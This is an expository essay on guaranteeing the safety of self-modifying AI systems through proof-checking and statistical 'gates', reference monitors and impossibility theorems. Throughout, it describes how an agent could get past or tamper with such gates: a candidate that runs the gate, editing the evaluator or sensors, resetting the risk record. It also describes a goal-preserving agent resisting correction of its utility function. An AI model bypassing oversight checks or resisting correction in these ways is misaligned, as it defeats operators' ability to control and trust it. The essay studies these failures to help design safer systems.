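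The verification revealed two minor bugs that many careful people had missed when reading the kernel, even though it is only 1,700 lines long. One was a missing entry in a table of functions, and the other let the kernel accept some badly formed definitions. Neither seems to have made it possible to prove a false theorem.

The work took about four person-years, and the result still depends on trusting HOL4, a model of the processor, an operating system that almost certainly has bugs, and definitions that may not express what was intended. The soundness proof was carried out in HOL4 rather than in Milawa itself, and HOL4 has a stronger logic that can prove things about Milawa's logic that Milawa cannot. Harrison likewise had to add an axiom to the logic he used to prove that HOL Light's logic is consistent.

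### Reflection in higher-order logic

To adopt stronger reasoning, a system needs a principle of the form "if P is provable, then P is true". Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented such a principle in HOL4. HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which statements can be about functions and sets as well as individual objects. They used a formal copy of the logic inside HOL4, called inner HOL, and automated proofs that statements about this copy have the same meaning as the corresponding statements outside it.

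Gödel's theorem implies that HOL cannot establish the principle for itself without an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach by combining smaller sets or taking all their subsets. A set of that size provides a model in which every theorem of inner HOL is true. But proofs inside inner HOL cannot use this assumption, so the outer logic is always stronger than the inner one.

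They illustrate why this matters with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. If the part that checks new versions never changes, the designers need to establish only once that the checker is correct and that what it proves is true. If new versions may also change the checker, the same reasoning has to work again after each update.

Their solution counts the remaining updates. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and all the versions it leads to behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) mean that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before, above a basic infinite set. Before installing v, the system demands a proof that

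C(t) implies Safe(t, v), for every t.

The reflection principle then gives

C(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v), for every t.

Installing v uses one update, so if v is safe for t updates, the predecessor that installs it is safe for t + 1. The extra cardinal and the extra update cancel out, and the same argument works for the predecessor's predecessor. The argument still depends on the assumption that C(t) holds for every t. This follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, an even larger cardinal that set theorists often study but cannot prove to exist from their standard axioms.

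Here t has a definite meaning, whereas it was unclear what the unknown number k meant to the agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's earlier proposal. Fallenstein and Kumar also suggest an extensible version of HOL that would accept a sound new checker even if it can prove more than the old one. Milawa's fidelity claim rules out a new checker that can prove more.

This work has not shown that the method is practical for a real self-modifying system. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, mentions difficulties that the theory had not predicted, mainly because HOL lets one statement cover many data types. An external reviewer quoted by MIRI pointed out that the operating system was only a motivation and that nobody had yet worked through such a case.

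### A gate that every version keeps

Theorem provers produce statements, but an agent also acts, and its gate has to cover what each version does. If the gate itself never changes, a simple induction shows that all later versions are safe. Let G be the gate, and suppose that two conditions hold:

1. The first version obeys the policy, can replace itself only through G, and cannot alter G.
2. G accepts a successor only if the successor also obeys the policy, can replace itself only through G, and cannot alter G.

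The second version runs only because G accepted it, so by condition 2 it obeys the policy and keeps G. The third version must therefore pass G too, and the same reasoning applies to every later version, whatever method the agent uses to produce it. "Obeys the policy" has to cover every state in which the successor might take over, including one where the tank is nearly full.

People can make this argument once, before the system starts. No version has to prove that its own logic is sound, because G does not depend on which version is running. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin similarly proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each modification, so that people can still prove properties of the whole system.

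Several things can break the induction:

| Failure | Why the argument stops | Example in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A route around the gate | A new version runs without G's approval | The controller downloads "settings" that are really instructions, and follows them |
| An editable gate | Later versions face a different gate | A tidy-up of shared code changes a function that G calls |
| A changed specification | G correctly checks the wrong policy | Someone raises the limit in the policy file from 100 to 105 litres |
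| An unsound gate | Condition 2 was false from the start | G ignores the time for which the valve must hold its setting |

A system can bypass the gate by modifying itself through physical actions. Everitt and colleagues, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, mention a robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. Both actions change how the machine will act from then on, and a gate that examines only proposed code would miss them.

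Comparing the gate's code with a stored copy detects direct edits, but changes to the policy file, the compiler or the processor's clock can also alter the gate's verdicts. All of these belong to the trusted base. Gates that rely on statistical tests need a protected layer for the same reason.

Milawa's method can improve the gate without breaking the induction. The system can replace G with a faster gate after a proof that the faster gate accepts only successors that G would accept, so condition 2 still holds. A gate that accepts more successors than G needs a different argument, because it might accept unsafe ones.

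### What a reference monitor must satisfy

Computer security has had a similar list of requirements since 1972. According to *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, a US Air Force study asked what kind of computer system could guarantee security even if its users were hostile. Until then, engineers had mostly looked for flaws and repaired them, but they could not tell when they had finished, because finding no more flaws might only mean that the testers had run out of ideas.

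The study's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that decides on every attempt to access protected data. It must meet three demands:

- The system always invokes it, so there is no route around it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The first two demands correspond to conditions in the induction, and the third gives people a realistic chance of showing that the gate is sound. For a self-modifying agent, the ban on tampering must cover both the policy and the code that enforces it. Otherwise the agent could leave that code intact and change what the gate checks.

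The three requirements still appear in a current US security standard, in the control reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*. But the standard leaves this control out of all its baselines, the sets of measures it recommends by default, even the one for high-risk systems, so an operator cannot assume that an ordinary secure computer has a reference monitor.

The first demand is particularly hard to meet when the system is a language-model agent. If the agent can run arbitrary commands, it can write a second program and start it without calling this a rewrite. The gate then has to control which programs the agent starts, as well as which successors it installs.

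### When an agent would want to change itself

A gate is easier to protect if the agent has no reason to get past it. Everitt and colleagues studied this with their models of self-modification, in which the agent can change its controller or utility function at any step. The agent maximises the expected value of

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …,

where each u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Whether the agent wants to modify itself depends on how it evaluates the future:

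| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future actions to come from | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or future controller; the result is the same | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present controller | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The controller it will actually have then | Avoids harmful changes |

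In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves, and a bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function. A hedonistic agent sets its utility to 1 in every situation. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its total discounted utility is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible value, however badly it plays. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep its high score.

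The ignorant agent does not account for how changing its controller will affect its later moves. It rates keeping its controller and replacing it with a useless one equally, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent rejects the command because its future self would no longer try to win and would do worse by its present standard.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first controller is optimal, every later controller also chooses optimal actions by the original utility function. The proof is an induction like the one for the gate. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so a successor that would act worse after any one of them has a lower expected value, and the optimal controller does not choose it. A successor may still contain bad rules for situations that its own actions never lead to.

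*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent would not change its utility function, but assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues show, without that assumption, that the agent makes only harmless changes even if it picks at random among equally good options.

The theorem suggests that a realistic agent will not try to replace its goals, but not that it will respect a gate. The model contains no gate, and its agent starts with an optimal controller, so it has nothing to gain from a rewrite, whereas a real agent can usually improve. Whenever the gate rejects a rewrite that would earn more utility, an agent that foresees the consequences has a reason to get around the gate, unless its utility function already counts doing so as a loss. A hedonistic agent has an even stronger reason to attack a gate that protects its goals.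 An ignorant agent has no such reason, but it might disable the gate by accident.

Goal preservation can also work against the designers. If they made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct it. If they wanted the agent to learn better goals over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because such exploration usually lowers the utility it expects. An operator who wants to keep these features must use the gate to protect them.

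The result applies to ideal agents that know exactly how each action would change them. Today's language-model agents do not calculate expected utility in this way, so the result is weak evidence about what they will do. It also covers only changes to the agent itself. The realistic chess player would not rewrite its utility function, but it might alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. The tank's controller could similarly interfere with the level sensor, and a gate that relied on the same sensor could not detect the interference.

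## What an automatic gate cannot guarantee

A gate can give wrong verdicts even if no version of the system can alter it. Moser and colleagues proved that any automatic gate that must always reach a verdict on whether a successor is better than the incumbent misjudges at least one possible successor, either by accepting one that is no better or by rejecting one that is better.

### A candidate that runs the gate

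In their model, every agent is a program with a true score J. The simplest version has one task, which a program solves by outputting 1:

J(p) = 1 if p eventually stops and outputs 1, and J(p) = 0 otherwise.

There is no time limit, so no algorithm can compute this score for every program. The gate V(p,q), however, must always stop and output 1 (accept q) or 0 (reject q). By the theorem, no such gate is both sound and complete.

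To prove it, let p be a program that immediately outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. For any gate V, there is a candidate q that works as follows:

1. Run V(p,q).
2. If the verdict is 1, output 0.
3. If the verdict is 0, output 1.

This requires q to use its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows. For any program text e, let f(e) be a program that runs V(p,e) and outputs the opposite of the verdict. Producing f(e) is a mechanical edit that inserts e into a template. For any such edit, the theorem guarantees that some program behaves exactly like its edited version, so we can choose q to behave exactly like f(q).

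Since V always stops, q does too. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0, which is no better than J(p), so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1, so V has rejected an improvement and is not complete.

Adding a special rule for q would not repair the gate, because the modified gate is a different program with a different q. The result also holds for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as programs don't all get the same score. Moser and colleagues extend it to groups of agents that propose and review changes, since a single program can simulate the whole group.

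### Searching for an improvement

A gate has to judge every candidate it receives. Searching for an improvement might seem easier, because a searcher can choose a candidate that is easy to judge.

Moser and colleagues model a searcher S(p,e) that receives the incumbent p and the code e of a generator, which produces a list of candidates. The searcher must always stop and return either a candidate from the list or "none". It is sound if every candidate it returns is an improvement. It is weakly complete if it never returns "none" when the list contains an improvement. Again, no searcher can be both sound and weakly complete.

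A generator can make the searcher fail by proposing the same program q over and over, so that there is no easier candidate to choose. The program q runs S(p,e), then outputs 0 if the searcher returns a candidate and 1 if it returns "none". If the searcher returns q, then q is not an improvement. If it returns "none", then q is an improvement that it missed. The searcher fails even though it has the generator's full code.

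### Random, secret and changing gates

The proof works because q can compute the verdict by running the gate. One might therefore try to make the verdict unpredictable, for example with a randomized gate that is correct with probability at least two thirds on every pair of programs.

An ordinary program could simulate this gate for every possible sequence of tosses to compute its probability of accepting. If the gate tosses three coins and accepts after six of the eight sequences, that probability is 3/4. A new gate that accepts whenever this probability is at least one half would always be right, which the theorem rules out, so the random gate cannot exist either. This argument assumes that the gate stops after every sequence of tosses, but a 1956 result by de Leeuw and colleagues covers gates that merely stop with probability one.

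Keeping the gate's code secret is more useful in practice, because a proposer who does not know the code cannot deliberately write q. But q still exists, so the gate is still not both sound and complete. Secrecy also weakens over time, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate from past verdicts, scores and reviewers' comments. A generator that received no feedback could not do this, but Moser and colleagues consider withholding all feedback a strong restriction.

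A gate with memory can give different verdicts on the same candidate at different times. But in any one state it behaves like an ordinary gate, so some candidate defeats it in that state. If the gate has changed state by the time that candidate arrives, a different candidate defeats it in the new state.

### How close this is to Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem already implies much of this. If p is the program that outputs 0, then "q is better than p" depends only on what q computes, and it holds for some programs but not others, so no algorithm can decide it for every q. Zhang and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to show that improvement is undecidable in general.

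Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are classical and say their contribution is applying them to systems that improve themselves through a gate. Their proof also shows how a proposer with access to the gate could defeat it, and they add the result about searchers. Their most useful contribution for engineers is an account of what a gate can guarantee under a time limit and how that guarantee can still be misleading.

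### What a gate that demands proofs must miss

A gate can be sound if it does not have to be complete. It could require the proposer to supply a proof that J(q) > J(p) before accepting q, as in a Gödel machine. Such a gate always stops, and it is sound if the proof system is sound, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements.

An algorithm can list every pair of programs that such a gate could accept by going through all possible proofs, but no algorithm can list every real improvement. For any program M, let p run M and then output 1, and let q output 1 immediately. Then q is better than p exactly when M never stops. A full list of improvements would therefore eventually identify every program that never stops, and running all programs in parallel eventually identifies every program that stops. Together, the two searches would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

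The gate must miss infinitely many improvements. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add them to its list by hand and make the list complete, which is impossible.

In this example, the missing proof is about the incumbent, which never solves the task. If someone has already proved that the incumbent fails, every better q can easily be proved better with a record of the run in which it outputs 1. A requirement such as "the tank never overflows" is harder to prove, because the proof must cover the successor's behaviour forever. We also can't tell from the theorem what share of useful improvements the gate would miss.

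### Gates that estimate the risk

A gate could instead accept a small risk of error. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) shows that this leads to a tradeoff even when no candidate refers to the gate. The paper models the gate as a classifier that measures some features of a proposed change and accepts the change if they look safe enough. Safe and unsafe changes overlap in these features, so no cut-off separates them perfectly.

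Let δₙ be the probability of accepting an unsafe change at step n, and aₙ the probability of accepting a safe one. An operator would like the sum of all the δₙ to be finite, which limits the total risk, and the sum of all the aₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never ends. But for some constants C and β, with β between 0 and 1,

aₙ ≤ C δₙ^β.

If δₙ shrinks like 1/n² and β = 3/4, then aₙ is at most a constant times 1/n^1.5. The sum of these bounds is finite, so the system accepts only a limited number of improvements, however long it runs. This limit does not apply to some schedules on which the risk shrinks more slowly, but even then a classifier accepts few improvements over any realistic period.

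Suppose each change gets a safety score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves, with the safe average one standard deviation higher. A gate that accepts only one in a million unsafe changes needs a cut-off about 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, which is 3.75 above the safe average. Only about 87 in a million safe changes would pass.

A sound verifier avoids the tradeoff because it never accepts an unsafe change. If it can prove half of the safe changes safe, it accepts 500,000 out of a million safe changes. Scrivens tested a verifier that accepts a change to a model's parameters if the change is small enough for a bound on its effects to guarantee safety. The verifier accepted 35.2% of the safe changes to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. However, the guarantee in this test depended on estimated bounds, so it was not a full proof.

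### What a time limit restores

The impossibility results for gates and searchers depend on a score with no time limit. Moser and colleagues also define a bounded score:

J_T(p) = 1 if p stops within T steps and outputs 1, and J_T(p) = 0 otherwise.

If the searcher also examines only B candidates and allows a limited time to generate each one, a simple procedure works:

1. Run the incumbent for at most T steps and record its bounded score.
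2. Generate the next candidate, and skip it if this takes too long.
3. Run the candidate for at most T steps.
4. Return the candidate if its bounded score is higher than the incumbent's. Otherwise, go back to step 2.
5. After B candidates, answer "none".

This procedure always stops. Any candidate it returns has a higher bounded score than the incumbent. If at least one of the B candidates has a higher bounded score, the procedure finds one, provided the generator produces all B in time. With 100 candidates and a limit of a million steps for generating each candidate and for each run, it simulates at most 201 million steps. The limits can also depend on the incumbent and the generator, as long as the searcher can compute them in advance.

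The self-referring candidate now runs out of time. It has to run the searcher, which simulates the candidate for up to T steps. To finish within T steps, the candidate would have to complete a simulation of its own whole run before that run ended. Its bounded score is therefore 0, and the searcher correctly passes it over.

If no other candidate is better, the searcher returns "none". The self-referring candidate would then output 1 if it ran for long enough, so the searcher has still missed an improvement by the true score, and its guarantee covers only the bounded score.

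The guarantee extends to agents that interact with an environment only if the agent has a fixed number of steps, limited computing time for each step, and finitely many possible actions and observations. The probabilities and rewards must also be fractions that the gate can compute exactly. In a ten-step simulation of the tank where the level can change in three ways at each step, the gate would have to go through 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories for each candidate. If the rewards can be arbitrary real numbers, no algorithm can always tell whether one score is strictly higher than another, so the gate might instead require a minimum margin.

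### Higher test scores and worse programs

A gate can be correct about the bounded score in every round while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues prove this with a benchmark of 2k tasks and a time limit of T steps per task. The bounded score counts the tasks a program solves within the limit, and the true score counts all the tasks it eventually solves.

With k = 3, there are six tasks and four versions of the program. In the table, "fast" means the version solves the task immediately, and "slow" means it waits T + 1 steps and then gives the right answer.

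| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | Fast | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Wrong | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | Fast | Fast | Slow | Slow | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | Fast | Fast | Fast | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three rewrites makes one slow solution fast and breaks another slow one. The gate records only the gain, because a solution that exceeds the time limit scores 0, the same as a wrong one. It therefore accepts all three rewrites, and the system ends up with half as many correct solutions as it had at the start.

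No version tries to deceive the gate, and none contains the gate's code. An agent that optimises its benchmark score could plausibly go through a similar sequence, for instance by replacing a slow, thorough method with a quick one that handles fewer cases.

Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit in each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. If the longer limit exceeds T plus the waiting time, the four versions score 6, 5, 4 and 3, which makes the decline obvious. But p₃ has no slow solutions left, so it scores 3 under either limit. A longer test of p₃ alone would not show the decline, so the operator needs saved copies of earlier versions for comparison.

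A longer fixed limit has the same weakness as a short one, because solutions can be even slower. No one yet knows how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

### Whether safety survives the next rewrite

An operator might not need each successor to be better, only to remain safe. That is also undecidable in general.

Let Φ be a fixed procedure that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). Assume that what Φ(x) computes depends only on what x computes, not on how x is written. Φ preserves the safety status of x if x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. Whether it does so is then a property of what x computes. If Φ preserves the status of some programs but not others, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether Φ preserves its status.

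Knowing that the incumbent is safe sometimes helps determine whether safety survives modification. For example, if Φ turned every program into the same unsafe one, a safe incumbent would always become unsafe. For other procedures, this knowledge is not enough.

Suppose that the tank's program takes a day number and outputs a schedule for the valve, which stays shut if there is no schedule. The program is safe if its schedule for day 0 does not overfill the tank. Every midnight, Φ renumbers the days so that tomorrow becomes day 0. One possible program keeps the valve shut on day 0. For day 1, it runs another program M and, if M ever stops, outputs a schedule that overfills the tank. The gate can easily certify this program today. After midnight, the program will still be safe if and only if M never stops, and no algorithm can determine for every M whether it stops.

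Even for systems that never change, a gate cannot always be sound, complete and tractable. A tractable gate's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For programs with unlimited memory or inputs, Rice's theorem rules out a gate that is both sound and complete, however slow. For a single finite system, exhaustive search is sound and complete, but some checks have no tractable method unless P = PSPACE, which most computer scientists consider false. A check that must cover every possible finite system at once may again be undecidable, by Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem.

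| What the gate gives up | Example |
|---|---|
| Soundness | Accept every controller that passes 1,000 tests |
| Completeness | Accept a controller only if it comes with a short proof |
| Tractability | Examine every state that a finite controller can reach |

Adding tests after each rewrite does not make testing sound. Suppose version t handles situations 0 to t correctly but fails in situation t + 1. If the operator tests version t on situations 0 to t, every version passes even though every version is unsafe.

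### How much this matters for restricted designs

These theorems all concern the worst case. One objection is that engineers choose which programs to build, so they can avoid the ones that no gate can check.

Computer scientists had this argument earlier about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will harm people. Their proof is essentially the one about the boot sector, with harm to people in place of the forbidden write. CSER, a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure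 can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not belong to the restricted classes of programs that formal verification can handle. CSER replies that even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs. That is reasonable about AI in general, but many software agents can already write and run arbitrary code, and restricting them would make them less useful.

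*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building systems only from parts with proven properties and making sure that the systems always stop. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so in principle one could check its output for every possible input. Inputs of L bits require 2^L checks, which is about a million for 20 bits but far too many to run for a page of text. Replacing unacceptable outputs at runtime, as a post-posed shield does, takes less computation.

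Either method can fail when the network runs inside an agent. If the agent keeps calling the network until some condition holds, the whole system may run forever, even though each call finishes. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. This makes the agent's properties decidable, but checking them may still be impractical.

Restricted designs can support unlimited rounds of self-modification. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* describes a compiler with a proof that every program it produces behaves like the program it was given. If the compiler compiles its own source code, the proof applies to the result, which therefore behaves like the original compiler. The same argument covers any number of rounds. CakeML, an existing verified compiler, can compile itself this way. The new version may run faster, but the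 proof does not guarantee this. A proof about outputs also does not rule out other problems, such as leaking confidential information through the time the compiler takes to run.

The objection is therefore right that these theorems do not rule out safe self-modification, and they do not establish how often a gate will fail. But a self-improving system may generate thousands of candidates and keep those that pass, which makes it more likely to find the gate's rare mistakes. The example with six tasks shows that a gate can mislead its operator even when all the programs are simple and none deliberately exploits the gate.

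### What people and monitors can add

The theorems apply to gates that are computer programs. Moser and colleagues point out that the theorems do not constrain a gate that consults a person. People would not necessarily judge better, though. Reviewers also have limited time, and one who saw only the bounded scores would have approved all three rewrites in the example.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people need a veto over self-modification and should audit the system regularly, because a program with full power to modify itself can rewrite its own safety rules. But a fixed automatic gate on separate hardware would also be out of the program's reach. The better argument for involving people is that they can question whether the benchmark still measures what they want, which an automatic gate with a fixed score does not do.

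A runtime monitor can still block a dangerous command from a successor that the gate wrongly accepted. But the monitor cannot determine from a single run whether the previous version would have done better. To find that out, the operator has to run both versions on the same tasks and decide how many results are enough.

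## Statistical evidence in place of proof

An operator can choose between two versions of an agent by comparing their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. Chance affects these scores, so a version that is no better can still score higher. Statistical tests can limit the risk of ever accepting such a version, even over an endless series of rewrites, but they often need far more evidence than a single benchmark run provides.

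### Agents that keep what scores well

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with test results. The system starts with one coding agent, built around a language model that never changes, and collects rewritten versions in an archive. In each round it picks a version to rewrite, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That version reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

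After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. The rewrites added more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. The rewritten agent also did better with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% compared with the original agent's 19.0%.

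These improvements are real, but a higher score does not guarantee a real improvement. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the original solved about 14% of each. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate the gain. Suppose 80 versions of an agent all have an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The best of them will typically solve about 39 tasks, or 65%, by luck alone. *Darwin Gödel Machine* calls benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient indicators" of general progress. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that edits selected by score can also make an agent lose abilities it had before.

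The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, addresses another weakness of benchmark scores. A version that scores well may have worse descendants than one that scores poorly. The machine therefore rates each version by the results of its whole lineage. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how the machine represents each lineage's success rate by a probability distribution, draws a random value from each distribution and expands the lineage with the highest draw. Lineages with few results have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce the highest draw and are expanded further.

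This method's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a machine that knew the true productivity of every lineage could simulate a Gödel machine. The actual system has only estimates, so that guarantee does not apply to its choices. With the language model GPT-5-mini, the method produced an agent that solved 61.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision*. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system that scored 78.3% on a 60-task subset, but it used a different language model, so the scores do not show which method is better.

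### Testing a frozen candidate

Wu and colleagues posted *Statistical Gödel Machines* in October 2025 and later revised it. Their method can take candidate modifications from any source, including a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but installs one only if it passes a separate statistical test.

Suppose each trial for the tank is a simulated day with randomly drawn water demand. A controller scores 1 if it meets an energy target that day and 0 otherwise. The candidate and the incumbent run on the same day, so an unusually hard day affects both. The trial's result is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, which is 1, 0 or −1. The true gain μ is the average of this difference over all the days the simulator could draw.

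The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate candidates and screen them with development data.
2. Pick one, then freeze the candidate, the incumbent, the score, the way of drawing trials and the test.
3. Give the test the next number k and reserve a risk αₖ for it, before seeing any results.
4. Run fresh paired trials. Install the candidate only if it passes and is exactly the version that the test examined.
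5. Record the result and the risk spent, even if the candidate failed or the test was interrupted.

The trials have to be fresh because the development data helped choose the candidate and may overstate its performance. Recording failed tests prevents the system from repeating tests until a poor candidate passes by chance. For the same reason, restarting the system must not reset k to 1.

An ordinary statistical test needs a sample size fixed in advance. If the operator keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good, the error rate rises. Wu and colleagues also describe a test that allows checking at any time. It works like a series of bets on the candidate, starting with a stake of 1. Each bet risks a fraction λ of the current stake, so a trial with result X multiplies the stake by 1 + λX. When the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake does not grow on average,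 and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.025, the gate accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 40. If λ is 0.25, a run of 17 wins from the start is enough.

### Adding up the risks

The main theorem bounds the chance of ever accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. If the risks αₖ add up to at most δ, the total error budget, this chance is also at most δ, however many candidates the system tests.

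The proof is short. Let Fₖ be the event that test k accepts a candidate that is no better. If the test is valid, the probability of Fₖ is at most αₖ, whatever happened earlier. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃ or …) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

The tests do not have to be independent. This matters because each candidate depends on what the system has already accepted and learned.

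One suitable schedule sets the risk for the kth test at αₖ = δ/(k(k+1)). Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first K risks add up to δ(1 − 1/(K+1)), which is less than δ. With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045. If every test instead had a risk of 0.05, the probability of at least one false acceptance in 40 independent tests of worthless candidates could reach 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

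If the scoring measure stays the same and only accepted candidates replace the incumbent, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every replacement is a true improvement, so performance never falls. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will accept any candidate.

### What the evidence costs

For a test with a fixed sample size, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired trials that is enough to accept a candidate with true gain μ with probability at least 1 − β:

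n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

The table shows the results of this formula for δ = 0.05, the schedule above and β = 0.1 (a 90% chance of accepting the improvement).

| True gain | Paired trials at the first test | Paired trials at the tenth test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 59,000 | 92,000 |
| 0.05 | 9,500 | 14,700 |
| 0.20 | 590 | 920 |

Small gains take many trials to detect because the number of trials grows with 1/μ². The shrinking risk has less effect because the number of trials depends only on its logarithm. The operator would have to run both versions through a 500-task benchmark 118 times to collect 59,000 pairs.

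The formula gives a sufficient number of trials, and a better test may need fewer, but there is a limit to how much a better test can help. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a gain of 0.10 when every trial is a win or a loss and the gate may use at most 512 trials. Their betting test detected the gain 28.7% of the time with a risk of 0.05, but only 4.6% with the tenth test's smaller risk. No valid test could exceed 14.6% at that smaller risk. An operator who wants to detect small improvements late in a run therefore has to allow more trials.

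### Experiments with known answers

Counting false acceptances requires knowing the true quality of every candidate, so Wu and colleagues used a problem small enough to calculate completely. The system estimated the areas under 36 curves and chose one of seven levels of detail for the calculation. The system's true score was the share of the 36 answers that were accurate enough. Each of the 2,000 runs had 40 rounds, and in each round the system proposed a different level of detail and screened it on eight paired trials.

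| Rule for accepting a candidate | Runs with a non-improving acceptance | Final score | Paired trials per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the screening | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Also passes a test with a risk of 0.05 each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Also passes a test within the total error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

A separate test on fresh evidence prevented many errors, but it raised the final score by less than two percentage points and used almost nine times as many trials. Using a total error budget had no visible benefit over testing each candidate at the 0.05 level. When the answers had to be ten times as accurate, even screening alone made no errors, and all three rules that accepted candidates reached the same final score.

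A second set of simulations did show a difference between the two testing rules. The system accepted a change that was not an improvement in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs with a risk of 0.05 per test, and in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with the total budget. Almost all of these errors were changes with no effect. The total budget also blocked more useful changes. When the largest available gain was 0.10, the system accepted about 0.3 improvements per run under the total budget, compared with 1.3 under the per-test rule. The reason to use a total budget is therefore its guarantee for long runs with many poor candidates, which these simulations did not test very hard.

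Wu and colleagues also used the method while training an image classifier. The first candidate, which had a lower learning rate, beat the incumbent by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh draws from a pool of images, so the gate installed it. The second scored 0.43 points higher on development data, but the difference disappeared in the fresh test, so the gate kept the incumbent. Two decisions are too few to measure an error rate. The revised paper no longer counts several acceptances from its earlier training experiments as certified, because the confidence bounds in its graphs did not support them.

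### What the certificate leaves out

The theorem covers only one declared score and one way of drawing trials, and that score can rise while true quality falls. If the operator starts to count valve wear as well as energy, earlier acceptances do not show that the controller improved by the new measure. If new residents with different habits move into the building, the old trials no longer represent its demand for water, and the operator needs new evidence.

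The agent must also be unable to change the evaluator. Wu and colleagues put the scoring code, the access to test data, the test itself and the record of risk already used in a protected layer that candidates cannot modify. An agent that could reset the record could give itself a new error budget after every failure. Changing the protected layer requires a separate argument for why the new test is valid and how its risk fits into the total.

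The score is an average, so a candidate can improve it and still cause rare disasters. Suppose the incumbent meets the energy target on 80% of days and never floods the building. A candidate that meets the target on 90% of days and floods the building on 1% has a higher score, and a correct test would accept it. The operator could add a large penalty for flooding to the score, or use a shield to prevent flooding.

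A certificate for one trained controller does not cover another trained by the same method from a different random start. To certify the method, the operator would have to compare many complete training runs.

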